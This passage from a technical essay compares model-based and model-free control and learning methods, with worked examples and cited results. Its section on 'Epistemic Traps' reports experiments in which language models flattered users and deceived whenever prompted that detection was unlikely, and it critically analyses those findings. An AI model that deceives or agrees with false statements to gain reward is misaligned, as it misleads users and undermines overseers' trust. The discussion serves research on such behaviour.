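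The routes differ only if the designer treats as free some quantities that the target response already determines. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, estimating three policy parameters instead of the two system parameters more than doubled the variance of the first gain.

The extra freedom can help when the policy has to be simpler than the ideal one. *Data-Driven Model Reference Control Design by Prediction Error Identification* (Campestrini, Eckhard and colleagues, 2015) compares two ways of controlling the water level in a plant where water flows through two tanks in turn. The model-based version treated the plant as a single tank and estimated two parameters. The direct version estimated four parameters of a standard industrial controller. The average squared deviation from the target response was 2.04 cm² for the model-based version and 0.13 cm² for the direct one. In a simulation where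 the ideal policy was available to both versions, the model-based one did slightly better.

Counting parameters also helps to explain a result that seems to favor doing without a model. Formentin, van Heusden and Karimi (2013), in *Model-based and data-driven model-reference control*, found that a direct method can reach a lower average cost than an indirect one, even though its policy estimates vary more. But their indirect method used a model with 180 coefficients, and it beat the direct method when given the correct low-order model instead.

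### Avoided or hidden

Whether a stored-data method avoids a model's error depends on what its implicit model can represent. The heat pump in the first section warms the room by a quadratic function of its power. With records at 2 and 4 kW, the stored-data controller made the same mistake as the fitted straight line and chose 2.38 kW instead of 2 kW.

Suppose the designer adds a row with the square of the power to the stored data and requires every combination to be consistent in both rows. Within the heat pump's range, the only combination that then gives a rise of 1 °C is a single hour at 2 kW, so the controller correctly picks 2 kW. A designer who fitted a parabola to the same two settings would also have picked 2 kW, so in both cases the squared term removes the error.

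In Krishnan and Pasqualetti's linear systems, the direct method avoids the error from assuming too low an order because the designer never has to choose an order. But the designer still has to assume that the system is linear and that it will behave as it did during the experiments. If either assumption is wrong, the direct method also produces an error.

The word "hidden" may overstate how hard such an error is to find. In the restricted version, the designer can compute YU⁺ and compare its predictions with the outputs of a new experiment. Large effects of later inputs on earlier outputs are a sign that noise dominates. In DeePC, the controller predicts a trajectory at every step, which the designer can compare with what happens next. Weights like 101 and −20 are also a warning. With virtual reference feedback tuning, the designer has less to check. The fitted equation predicts the recorded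 inputs, so a good fit is little evidence of what the system will do under the new policy.

As with an explicit model, a comparison on data from the old policy may miss an error that matters only under the new one.

### Do capable agents contain a world model?

The implicit models so far follow from the formulas that produce the policy. A neural network trained by model-free reinforcement learning has no such formula, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what can be inferred from its behaviour. The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or a pair of alternative sequences, either of which will do. Its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success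 must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anybody who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. To find the probability P that pressing a button opens a door, the experimenter offers a bet on the next hundred presses. The agent can start with one action and aim for at most 30 openings, or start with another and aim for more than 30. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative. By varying the number 30, the experimenter finds where the agent switches sides, and dividing that number by 100 gives an estimate of P. The theorem bounds the error of the estimate by

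√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and a perfect agent, this is about 0.07. It falls to 0.007 at a depth of 10,001.

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, that its rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition excludes permanent damage, such as a machine that stays broken once it breaks. The agent's choices must also be deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent observes only in part. Oddly, as Cifuentes points out, the goals in the second extension refer to the true state, so the agent can reach a goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, an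 agent that saw nothing useful could be optimal without knowing the environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

Many model-free agents fall outside the theorem because they have only one task. A policy that always runs the machine on setting A is compatible with any beliefs under which A is the better setting, so we can infer nothing more from it about how often either setting breaks the machine. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goal concerns only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing any transition probability. The heating controller in Leuven, which learned when to switch a heater on and off, planned further ahead but had a single objective, so the theorem doesn't show that it contained a model of the house.

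Even a general agent may know little about rare events. For a breakdown probability of 1%, a depth of 101 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that acts as if breakdowns never happened. Reducing the error bound to 0.001 would require a depth of about 20,000. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, but a rare breakdown can be the aspect that determines which policy is best.

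The theorem only partly supports the claim that a capable model-free agent holds a model that can be wrong, just as an explicit model can. It links competence to accuracy, so it proves that the model recoverable from a highly capable agent is approximately right. It also implies that if the reconstruction of a 50% transition is off by 0.2 at a depth of 101, there must be some goal on which the agent achieves no more than about an eighth of the best possible chance of success. But this doesn't show that a wrong model caused the failure. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

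A version of the result also covers agents with false beliefs. If an agent acts almost optimally by the standards of its own model, the same questions recover that model, right or wrong. This version assumes that the model exists, so it cannot serve as evidence that it does. An engineer could still use it to reconstruct what a network's choices imply about the world and compare that with measurements. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

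## Choosing a policy by real trials instead of a model

Methods that compute a policy from stored data still contain an implicit model. A designer who wants to do without one can run candidate policies on the real system, measure what each one earns and keep the best. The case for doing this rests on five premises:

1. A measured return contains no model error.
2. The designer can afford the trials, and they do no serious harm.
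3. The system later behaves as it did during the trials.
4. The search reaches a good policy.
5. The measured reward is what the designer wants.

Planning with a learned model also requires a stable system, a good search and the right reward, so the choice between the two approaches depends mostly on whether avoiding model error is worth running the trials.

### The price of a measurement

Given enough trials, a policy's measured average return comes as close to its true mean return as the designer likes, unlike the prediction of a misspecified model. The objection is that this can take a very large number of trials.

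Suppose two policies have mean returns that differ by 0.1, and single returns have a standard deviation of 1. After n trials of each policy, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

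0.1 = (1.96 + 0.84) √(2/n),

which gives about 1,570 trials of each policy. At one trial a day, the comparison would take more than eight years. If the difference were 0.05, it would take four times as long.

A designer who only has to choose between the policies needs fewer trials. After about 142 trials of each, the policy with the higher average return is the better one 80% of the time, and a wrong choice lowers the return by only 0.1 per run. Testing both policies under the same conditions also reduces the number of trials needed. If their returns then have a correlation of 0.9, about 157 pairs of trials are enough for the original test. However, a real house can't be tested twice under the same conditions, because no two weeks of weather are identical.

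Choosing among many policies brings back the optimizer's curse, so the designer needs fresh trials to find out how good the winner really is.

### Iterative feedback tuning

Comparing policies one pair at a time is slow when a controller has several adjustable numbers. It would be faster to know in which direction to change them. The difficulty is that the slope of the cost depends on the unknown system. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) describe *iterative feedback tuning*, which obtains this slope from experiments. In the simplest version, the controller computes its input from the difference between a reference signal r and the output y, as u = C(r − y). Each round has four steps:

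1. Run the loop with the usual reference and record the error r − y.
2. Run the loop again with that recorded error as the reference.
3. Pass the new output through the filter C′/C, where C′ is the derivative of the controller with respect to the parameter. This estimates how y changes with the parameter.
4. Combine this estimate with the recorded error to get the slope of the cost, and move the parameter a little way downhill.

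The method works because the derivative of y equals (C′/C)·T(r − y), where T is the effect of the whole loop on a reference signal. The designer knows C and C′ but not T, so the additional run feeds r − y into the real loop as its reference, which produces T(r − y).

For example, suppose a system doubles its input, but the designer doesn't know this. The controller is u = k(r − y), with k = 1 and r = 1. The output settles at 2/3, leaving an error of 1/3. Running the system again with this error as the reference gives an output of 2/9. Multiplying that output by C′/C, which is 1/k = 1 here, gives an estimated slope of y with respect to k of 2/9. The exact formula, y = 2k/(1 + 2k), has the same slope at k = 1.

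For a linear system, Hjalmarsson and colleagues prove that the parameters converge to a point where the slope of the cost is zero, provided that all signals stay bounded and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The controller can be much simpler than the system. The chemical company Solvay used the method on controllers that were already running its plants. The variance fell by between 25%, for the flow in an evaporator, and 87%, for the temperature in a distillation column, typically after two to six rounds.

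The measured cost is free of model error, but the estimated slope relies on the system being linear and on both runs starting from the same state. In *Learning to Tune with Biased Gradients*, Martínez-Jiménez, Miller-Murphy and colleagues (2026) tested the method on car throttle valves, where friction violates both assumptions. A sticking valve can rest at the same angle with different motor inputs, so the additional run starts with an unknown offset. If the offset added 0.05 to the output in the example above, the estimated slope would be 0.27 instead of 0.22. A smaller reference signal makes this error worse because it shrinks the useful part of the output but not the offset.

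In simulations of ten valves, the estimated slope pointed downhill at only 69% of the settings in the low-cost half of the range, compared with 93% without friction. Even without measurement noise, 19% to 46% of the runs had a higher cost after 40 rounds than at the start. Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend using a separate validation test to decide when to stop. The designer could also estimate the slope by changing one parameter at a time and measuring the cost directly. This doesn't require linearity, but it takes two runs per parameter in every round.

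### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods find the slope by adding randomness to the actions. In the earlier example, the payoff is u − u² and the best action is 0.5. An agent that currently plays 0.2 adds a perturbation of +0.1 or −0.1, each with probability one half. It multiplies the measured payoff by the perturbation and divides by 0.1². With +0.1, the payoff is 0.21 and the result is 2.1. With −0.1, the payoff is 0.09 and the result is −0.9. The average is 0.6, which is the slope of the payoff at 0.2.

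If the agent moves by a quarter of the estimated slope each time, it goes from 0.2 to 0.35, then to 0.425, and continues towards 0.5, where it earns 0.25. The planner that relied on a straight line fitted to actions between 0 and 0.4 picked 1 and earned nothing.

Single estimates of 2.1 and −0.9 scatter widely around 0.6. The agent can reduce the scatter by subtracting a *baseline* from the payoff before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.15, the average of the two payoffs, both perturbations give an estimate of exactly 0.6. If each payoff also contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the baseline reduces the standard deviation of a single estimate from 1.8 to 1.

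For a policy that acts over many steps, a widely used version is REINFORCE. With a linear policy it works as follows:

1. At each step, take the action Kxₜ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is a small random perturbation with variance σ².
2. After the run, work out Ψₜ, the cost that followed step t minus a baseline.
3. Add up ηₜxₜᵀΨₜ over the run and divide by σ². The result g estimates the slope of the cost with respect to K.
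4. Replace K by K − αg, where α is the step size, and start again.

A perturbation that precedes unusually high costs thus pushes the policy away from such actions.

### Whether the search reaches a good policy

Following the slope can lead to a policy that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. This is a serious objection even in the linear quadratic problem, where the cost function is not convex. Two policies can both work well while the policy halfway between them makes the loop unstable.

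*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proves that a policy's cost exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the squared slope of the cost. A policy with zero slope is therefore optimal, and the search cannot get stuck at a worse one. The proof requires that the starting states vary in every direction and that the initial policy already stabilises the system. An unstable loop has infinite cost, so the search has no slope to follow.

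For other systems and simpler controllers, theory usually guarantees only that the search reaches a point with zero slope. Hjalmarsson and colleagues found that it helps to start with an easy target, such as a slow response, and make it more demanding as the controller improves.

Some problems are much harder without a model. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, cite a family of tasks for which every model-free algorithm, under one formal definition of "model-free", needs a number of samples that grows like 2 to the power of the task's length. For a 20-step task, that is about a million samples, ignoring constants. A model-based algorithm needs a number that grows only polynomially with the length.

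### How many more trials a model-free method needs

Tu and Recht compared policy gradients with certainty-equivalent design when both use new runs of the real system. Their system is linear, with n state variables and d inputs. Control effort is not penalized, and the inputs can completely cancel the state's effect on the next step. The designer gets N runs of T steps each. The policy gradient method is REINFORCE with one of three baselines.

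The table shows how the suboptimality gap depends on these quantities for a simple family of such systems when N is large. The last column compares the methods for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 20, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent design | at most nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, advantage baseline | at least nd²/N | 5 |
| Policy gradient, value baseline | at least Tn²d/N | 200 |
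| Policy gradient, simple baseline | at least T²n³d/N | 40,000 |

The value baseline is the expected cost from the current state onwards, which is subtracted from the measured cost. The advantage version replaces the measured cost with the expected extra cost of the action just taken. An agent would normally have to estimate both, but Tu and Recht assume that it knows them exactly, which favours the policy gradient. They also prove that no method that runs linear feedback with added noise can do better than order nd/N over this family, so certainty-equivalent design has the best possible dependence on n and d.

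The difference probably arises because least squares uses every recorded state, whereas a policy gradient mainly uses the costs. The same pattern appears when the task is only to evaluate a given policy. For another family of systems, fitting a model to a run of T steps gives a squared error of order n²/T, while least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard model-free method, gives one of at least order n³/T.

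These results all assume that the model class is correct, so they show a penalty in estimation error but don't address misspecification. Suppose a wrong model class adds a lasting gap of 0.1. With the numbers above and all constants set to 1, the policy gradient with a value baseline would overtake the model-based design only after about 100,000 runs. That many runs may be acceptable for a robot in a simulator, but they are not acceptable for a distillation column.

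### When the system itself is the problem

In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues studied what happens when a linear system becomes harder to control. Their system has two states and one input that acts equally on both. Without control, one state grows by a factor of 1 + α at each step, while the other changes only through random disturbances. If α is zero, both states react identically to the input, so the controller can't change the difference between them. If α is large, the system is very unstable.

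Bernat and colleagues compared three values of α. At 0.02 and 8, the best controller had about ten times the cost of the best controller at 0.6. With enough data, certainty-equivalent design and a policy gradient both came close to the optimum in all three cases. Certainty-equivalent design took longer in the two difficult cases, and much longer at 0.02. The speed of the policy gradient depended so strongly on its settings that they drew no conclusion about it. They also had to give it a stabilising policy to start from, which they chose using their knowledge of the system.

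At α = 0.02, the policy gradient can find a nearly optimal policy that still performs badly. A designer who sees only the measured costs may then waste months improving the algorithm when the actuator is at fault. With a fitted model, the designer could estimate how controllable the system is, which would point to the actuator.

The model's predictions are poor evidence of real performance. With little data at α = 0.02, many of the certainty-equivalent controllers made the real loop unstable. For most of these, the model predicted a cost lower than any controller can achieve, so the controllers with the best predicted costs were often the worst in practice. Real trials would have revealed the instability, but only by running unstable loops.

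### Safety, changed conditions and the wrong reward

Trials are a bad way to learn about rare disasters. A policy that wrecks a machine in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without wrecking one, and the run that reveals the problem also wrecks the machine.

The usual way to limit the danger is to start from a controller that works and change it slowly, though this also keeps the search close to existing behaviour. Solvay's engineers could do this in loops where they were not allowed to interrupt control. The experiments themselves can still do harm. In some flexible mechanical structures, the extra run that iterative feedback tuning requires caused excessive vibrations. As a remedy, Hjalmarsson and colleagues mention computing the slope from a fitted model in the early rounds and switching to measured slopes once the controller has improved.

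Another objection is that conditions may change after the trials. In the valve simulations, tuning on movements between 30° and 60° did not reliably reduce the error on a test between 15° and 65°. Depending on the method, the median error on that test ranged from 6% lower to 16% higher than before tuning, because friction acts differently over the wider range. The answer is to run the trials over the whole range of later use, as Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues did on the real valves.

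A model fitted to the narrow range would not necessarily have done better. A model has the advantage when the designer can describe what has changed. If a robot arm has to carry a load 2 kg heavier, the designer can change one number in a physical model and compute a new policy, whereas the old returns were all measured with the lighter load.

Finally, trials improve only what the designer measures. Many controllers contain an integrator, which adds up past errors and so corrects a constant disturbance. Hjalmarsson and colleagues warn that tuning can cancel the integrator if the experiment contains no such disturbance and the system reaches its target without the integrator. The controller then scores very well but can no longer correct the constant disturbances it will face later. With noisy data, the imperfect cancellation can even reverse the sign of the controller's response to lasting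 errors and destabilise the loop. The designer can prevent this by adding a constant disturbance to the experiment.

A planner with a perfect model would make the same mistake, because it would optimise the same score. The objection is therefore a weak argument for models, although a designer who simulates a policy can notice strange behaviour before it happens on the real system.

### When the agent learns values

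Hill-climbing uses measured payoffs directly. Many other model-free methods learn a function that predicts the return of each action, and that function can be misspecified too.

Suppose an agent fits a straight line to the planner's record of actions and payoffs. It gets the same line, picks u = 1 and earns nothing. The agent has no model of how the system moves between states, but such a model was not the source of the error. New data don't solve the problem. Once about 7% of the data come from u = 1, the line's slope turns negative and the agent switches to u = 0, which also earns nothing.

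In Q-learning, the optimizer's curse can also spread from state to state, because each update carries any overestimate of the best next action's value into the estimated value of the action before it.

A learner can estimate values badly and still always choose the best action. Banerjee and Gopalan give an example with two actions that earn 20 and 18. The learner assumes that the first earns three times as much as the second, so it predicts 3θ and θ and estimates only θ. Its estimate of θ lies between 6.7 and 18, depending on how often it has tried each action. When the estimate is 18, it predicts 54 for an action that earns 20. But it always picks the better action, because 3θ exceeds θ for every positive θ.

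Their general condition requires the best fit to rank the right action first for every possible mix of data. Under this condition, if the ε-greedy algorithm explores with probability 1/√t at step t, its total loss after T steps grows only like √T. They also give a condition on multi-step problems under which fitted Q-iteration, a standard value-learning method, finds a nearly optimal policy despite arbitrarily large errors in its value estimates.

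The straight line in the payoff example violates the condition, since its slope changes sign with the data. If the rewards in the example with two actions are swapped, so that the first action earns 18 and the second earns 20, the same learner still prefers the first and loses 2 at every step, except when it explores. Whether a wrong value function is harmless therefore depends on the true rewards, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

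### A universal agent without a world model

The most general claim for model-free choice comes from the theory of *universal* agents, which should eventually do well in any environment from a very broad class. The classic example is AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter. An environment here is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action. AIXI starts with a class of environments ν and a prior weight w(ν) for each one. It combines them into a mixture,

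ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

and always takes the action that begins the best plan for ξ. AIXI is therefore a Bayesian planner with an extremely broad model class. No computer can run it exactly, but it serves as an ideal of model-based choice.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define a counterpart called AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. Its hypotheses are about returns instead of environments. Each one is a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's own return over the next H steps, based on the history and the action it is about to take. AIQI chooses as follows:

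1. For each available action, compute the expected return under a Bayesian mixture of these rules.
2. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise, pick an action at random.
3. When the actual return over H steps is known, use it to update the weights of the rules.

Because each return is known only after H steps, AIQI uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, so the return it last predicted is known before it predicts again. AIQI also rounds returns down to one of M levels.

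The main theorem shows that, with suitable settings, the value AIQI achieves eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible value from the current history onwards. This holds with probability one in every environment of the class. The settings can be demanding. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 1,307 predictors, at least 10,000 levels, returns measured over 917 steps, and at most one random action in 10,000 steps. It also gives no limit on how long AIQI may take to come within ε and stay there.

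The proof has three parts. First, the predictions converge to the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. Second, taking the action with the highest predicted return is then nearly the best single change the agent could make to its behaviour. Third, if no single change would help much at any point in the near future, the whole policy must be close to optimal. Without the random actions, the predictions could stay wrong for actions the agent never takes. Kim and Lee also cite a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets this standard for ε below 1/4, at least in a broad class of environments.

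The theorem makes a grain of truth assumption about returns, which means that one of the rules in the mixture must give the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This distribution depends on the environment and on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture. So the class of rules has to contain an accurate description of an agent that uses that same class. Kim and Lee show that this is possible with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in some cases.

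AIQI thus assumes that the agent's class contains the real distribution of returns, rather than the real environment. This assumption is easier to satisfy in that the rules don't have to predict observations, but harder in that they have to account for the agent's own behaviour. An AIQI agent limited to straight lines would have no guarantee in the payoff example. The result proves that a universal agent needs no explicit world model, but not that it can do without a correct class of hypotheses.

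AIQI can also do worse when its data come from somebody else's behaviour. Suppose a task takes five steps. Pressing button 1 every time earns 1, and starting with any other button earns 0.2 whatever follows. In the recorded data, an operator who starts with button 1 completes the sequence only 10% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. Starting with button 1 therefore earns 0.1 on average, so AIQI starts with another button and earns 0.2. An agent with a model of the task could combine the recorded steps and find the plan that earns 1. Kim and Lee use a task of this kind to prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from such data even when another agent could, whereas AIXI learns it whenever any policy can.

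They also compared computable approximations of AIQI and AIXI on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simple form of poker and a small grid. AIQI did better for the same computing time because it doesn't simulate plans. But its runs lasted 100,000 steps and AIXI's only 10,000, so this is an advantage in computation, not in the number of real trials. With far more computation, the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance.

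### Let the model propose and the trials choose

Models make it cheap to find candidates, and real trials are better at showing which candidate works. A designer can combine the two:

1. Fit one or more models and compute a few candidate policies from them.
2. Add the policy that is currently in use.
3. Run each candidate on the real system, starting cautiously.
4. Keep the one with the best measured return, and check it with fresh trials.

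In the payoff example, planning with the fitted line gives u = 1, planning cautiously within the recorded range gives 0.4, and the current action is 0.2. Real trials of these actions would give average payoffs of about 0, 0.24 and 0.16, respectively. If single payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25 trials of each action are enough to show that 0.4 is better than 0.2, and even fewer are enough to rule out u = 1.

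The best action, 0.5, was not among the candidates, so the trials could not find it. Even the best candidate may fall short of the best policy, and the trials may not pick the best candidate. More trials reduce only the second problem. If the designer also fits a parabola, 0.5 becomes a candidate. Telling it apart from 0.4 would again take about 1,570 trials of each, but choosing 0.4 by mistake would be only 0.01 worse.

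Tests on one of the throttle valves show why the final choice should not be based on the model. Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues had fitted a detailed simulation, or *digital twin*, to the valve's recorded behaviour. They tested five controllers on both the twin and the valve. One was tuned by hand, one was an older design, and the other three came from iterative feedback tuning on the valve itself. The tuning chose its steps using either Gauss–Newton, the standard rule, or Adam, which is common in machine learning.

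| Controller | Error on the twin | Error on the real valve |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, final | 6.68° | 7.46° |
| Older design | 6.73° | 7.14° |
| Adam, best stage | 7.00° | 6.72° |
| Gauss–Newton, final | 7.27° | 6.71° |
| Tuned by hand | 12.57° | 7.25° |

On the valve, the first four controllers ranked in the reverse of the order the twin gave, although the difference between 6.71° and 6.72° is negligible. A designer who trusted the twin would have installed the worst of the five controllers. Testing all five on the valve, with six 20-second runs each, takes about ten minutes.

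The designer still needs to keep dangerous candidates out of the trials, and a model used for this can also be wrong. The twin predicted that the valve would swing between 36° and 90° under the hand-tuned controller, which the real valve never did. A safety check based on the twin would have rejected a controller that had been working all along. This is a good reason to keep the current policy among the candidates whatever the model predicts.

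## Wrong beliefs that an agent's own actions confirm

An agent that learns while it acts partly chooses its own data. It uses its model to pick an action, observes the result, and refits the model to what it observed. If the model underestimates an action's value, the agent avoids that action and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. This loop isn't always harmful. In the small linear system with the faulty data sheet, repeated refitting led to the best policy even though one coefficient stayed wrong.

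### A policy and a belief that support each other

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined the resting points of this loop. Let σ(x) be the share of the time that the agent takes action x, Q(·|x) the real distribution of outcomes after x, and Q_θ(·|x) the distribution that the model predicts when its parameter is θ. The best-fitting models are those that minimise

Σₓ σ(x) D(Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x)).

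Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average difference between the log-likelihood of an outcome under the real distribution and under the model. The policy σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief over the best-fitting models makes every action σ uses optimal. An action the agent never takes has weight zero in the sum, so the model can be completely wrong about it and still fit perfectly.

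If the model class contains the real system, the definition includes two older ideas, Nash equilibrium and *self-confirming equilibrium*, as special cases. The agent's beliefs are correct in a Nash equilibrium, while in a self-confirming equilibrium they may be wrong, but only about actions the agent does not take.

### A robot with two grips

Suppose a robot can pick up parts with grip A, which holds 60% of them, or grip B, which holds 80%. Many parts suit both grips, but in the robot's model each part suits exactly one. The model's only unknown is θ, the share of parts that suit A, so the robot predicts a success rate of θ for A and 1 − θ for B.

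If the robot uses A in a share π of its attempts, the best fit is

θ = 0.6π + 0.2(1 − π),

because a success with A and a failure with B both count as evidence of a part that suits A. After a long run of A alone, θ is 0.6. The model predicts 60% for A and 40% for B, so the robot continues with A. Its success rate is exactly what the model predicts, and it never discovers that B would hold 80%. Always using A is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Always using B is another, with θ = 0.2.

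Trying B occasionally doesn't help. If the robot uses B in every tenth attempt, θ falls only to 0.56, so the robot still favours A, even though B succeeds in 80% of the attempts that use it. The robot switches to B only if it uses B in more than a quarter of all attempts.

Even a Bayesian planner that accounts for the value of information would have no reason to experiment with B. In this model, an attempt with either grip reveals which kind of part it was, so trying B gives no information that trying A doesn't.

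### When such learners settle and when they cycle

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, work out where this loop leads in the long run. They track the share of time the learner has spent on each action. They prove that its beliefs concentrate on models that fit almost as well as possible given these shares, even if the shares keep changing. Each new action moves the shares a little towards the action that is best under those beliefs. These steps shrink like 1/t, so a generalised differential equation describes the path of the shares.

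In the grip example, using A more often raises θ, and a higher θ favours A. Esponda and colleagues prove that in self-reinforcing problems of this kind with one parameter, apart from borderline cases, the learner almost surely ends up repeating a single action. Which action it repeats depends on early luck and the initial belief. There is also an unstable equilibrium in which the robot uses A three quarters of the time and is indifferent between the grips, but the probability of ending up there is zero.

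Now suppose that A holds only 20% of the parts and B 40%. After a long run of A, the model predicts that B would hold 80%, and after a long run of B, it predicts that A would hold 60%. The robot therefore never stops switching, but the share of attempts in which it uses each one converges to 25% for A and 75% for B. It then holds 35% of the parts instead of the 40% it would hold by always using B.

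With more parameters, even the shares of each action may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, each of three actions raises a different component of the outcome, but the learner assumes that its actions have no effect. A long run of one action makes the next action look best, so the shares cycle forever. As the steps shrink, each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor.

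### Epistemic Traps

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI systems. They call an action *rationalisable* if it belongs to a set in which each action is optimal under some belief that fits the data from a mix of actions in the set. This definition covers cycles as well as equilibria.

Xu and colleagues' model of sycophancy is mathematically the same as the example of the two grips. An AI system can agree with a user's false statement or correct it, and is rewarded with probability p_S for agreeing and p_H for correcting. In the system's model, these two probabilities add up to 1. Xu and colleagues prove that correcting is the only rationalisable action exactly when p_H > 0.5 > p_S. An agent that knew both probabilities would correct the user whenever p_H > p_S. If both are above 0.5, either behaviour can persist, and if both are below 0.5, neither is stable.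 The paper's result on hallucination is the same theorem, with the actions relabelled as a fluent falsehood and a truthful answer.

In their model of deception, honesty yields 10, undetected deception yields 100 and detected deception yields −100. Deception yields more than honesty on average if the risk of detection is below 45%. The agent's beliefs about this risk are confined to a fixed interval. The agent deceives forever, however often it gets caught, if the whole interval lies below 45%, and is always honest if the whole interval lies above it.

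In the remaining case, the interval extends to both sides of 45% and the real risk is above 45%. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but deception is still rationalisable, which Xu and colleagues call "brittle alignment". This does not imply that deception would persist, because the underlying theorem proves only that behaviour that persists must be rationalisable. A Bayesian agent that kept deceiving in this situation would learn that the risk exceeds 45% and stop.

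The experiments used six language models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in more than 30,000 trials. In the sycophancy experiment, a model chose 50 times between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and its prompt showed the ten most recent results. The experiment covered 100 combinations of reward probabilities, with ten runs each. The models almost always corrected the user when p_H > 0.5 > p_S and almost always agreed in the opposite case. The results varied widely between runs when both probabilities were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

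In the deception experiment, models told in their prompts that the risk of detection was below 10% deceived almost every time, even when they were always caught. Those told that it was above 90% hardly ever did, even when detection was impossible. A third group had to estimate the risk from results but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. These models deceived less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when it was above 45%.

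### Is a language model a misspecified Bayesian?

The deception experiment mostly shows that the models followed instructions. The overconfident prompt even said "you rarely update this belief, even after failures".

The sycophancy experiment is more informative because its prompt didn't specify a belief. But a much simpler rule, "repeat the action if it earned a reward, otherwise switch", produces a similar pattern without any beliefs. This rule switches on 90% of steps when both reward probabilities are 10%. It switches on 10% of steps when both are 90%, so short runs can then look very different from one another. If the probability is 10% for agreeing and 90% for correcting, the rule agrees 10% of the time.

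The paper's comparison is also uneven, because its benchmark agent is given the reward probabilities instead of learning them. A learner with a correct model class can also get stuck if it explores too little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that misspecification caused the behaviour.

Xu and colleagues justify the Bayesian description with theoretical work that treats learning from examples in a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference. But the convergence theorems require evidence to accumulate without limit, and these prompts held only ten results. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure the models' estimates of the reward probabilities, so it is unknown whether the models represented the two probabilities as adding up to 1. A large network could easily represent them separately. The theory describes one way bad behaviour could survive training, but these experiments don't establish that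 it does.

### Policies that hide the parameters that matter

A controller can confirm its own mistake even when its model class is correct. Suppose a system follows x′ = ax + bu + w, where the noise w has variance 1, and each step costs 0.82x² + u². A designer who believes that a = 0.6 and b = 1 computes the best policy, u = −0.3x, and expects x′ = 0.3x + w. In reality, a = 0.75 and b = 1.5, but the system still follows x′ = 0.3x + w under this policy because 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Data from this policy therefore can't reveal the mistake, even though the best policy for the real system is about u = −0.345x.

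Control engineers say that such data lack *persistent excitation*. The data can identify both coefficients only if the state and input keep varying independently of each other. Here the input is always −0.3 times the state, so the data determine only a − 0.3b.

Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, uses a two-state version of this example to study when the missing information matters. The answer depends on whether every change to the system that is undetectable under the optimal feedback also leaves that feedback unchanged, to a first approximation. Liu considers systems near a known one, with a range of uncertainty that shrinks as the number of steps T grows. The lowest achievable regret grows like log T if this condition holds and the best policy varies within the range, and like √T if the condition fails. The learner therefore only has to identify the part of the system that affects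 the best policy.

*Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) had already shown that regret of order log² T is possible in two favourable cases, one where the designer knows B, and one where the designer knows A and the optimal policy responds to the state strongly enough in every direction. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) shows that in unfavourable cases, a policy with low regret stays so close to the optimal one that it produces little information, which forces regret of at least order √T.

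### What probing costs

The usual remedy is *probing*, or adding a small random signal to the input. If the signal in the example has variance v, n steps of probing give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 1/√(nv), because the other data have already determined a − 0.3b. With v = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish b = 1.5 from b = 1.

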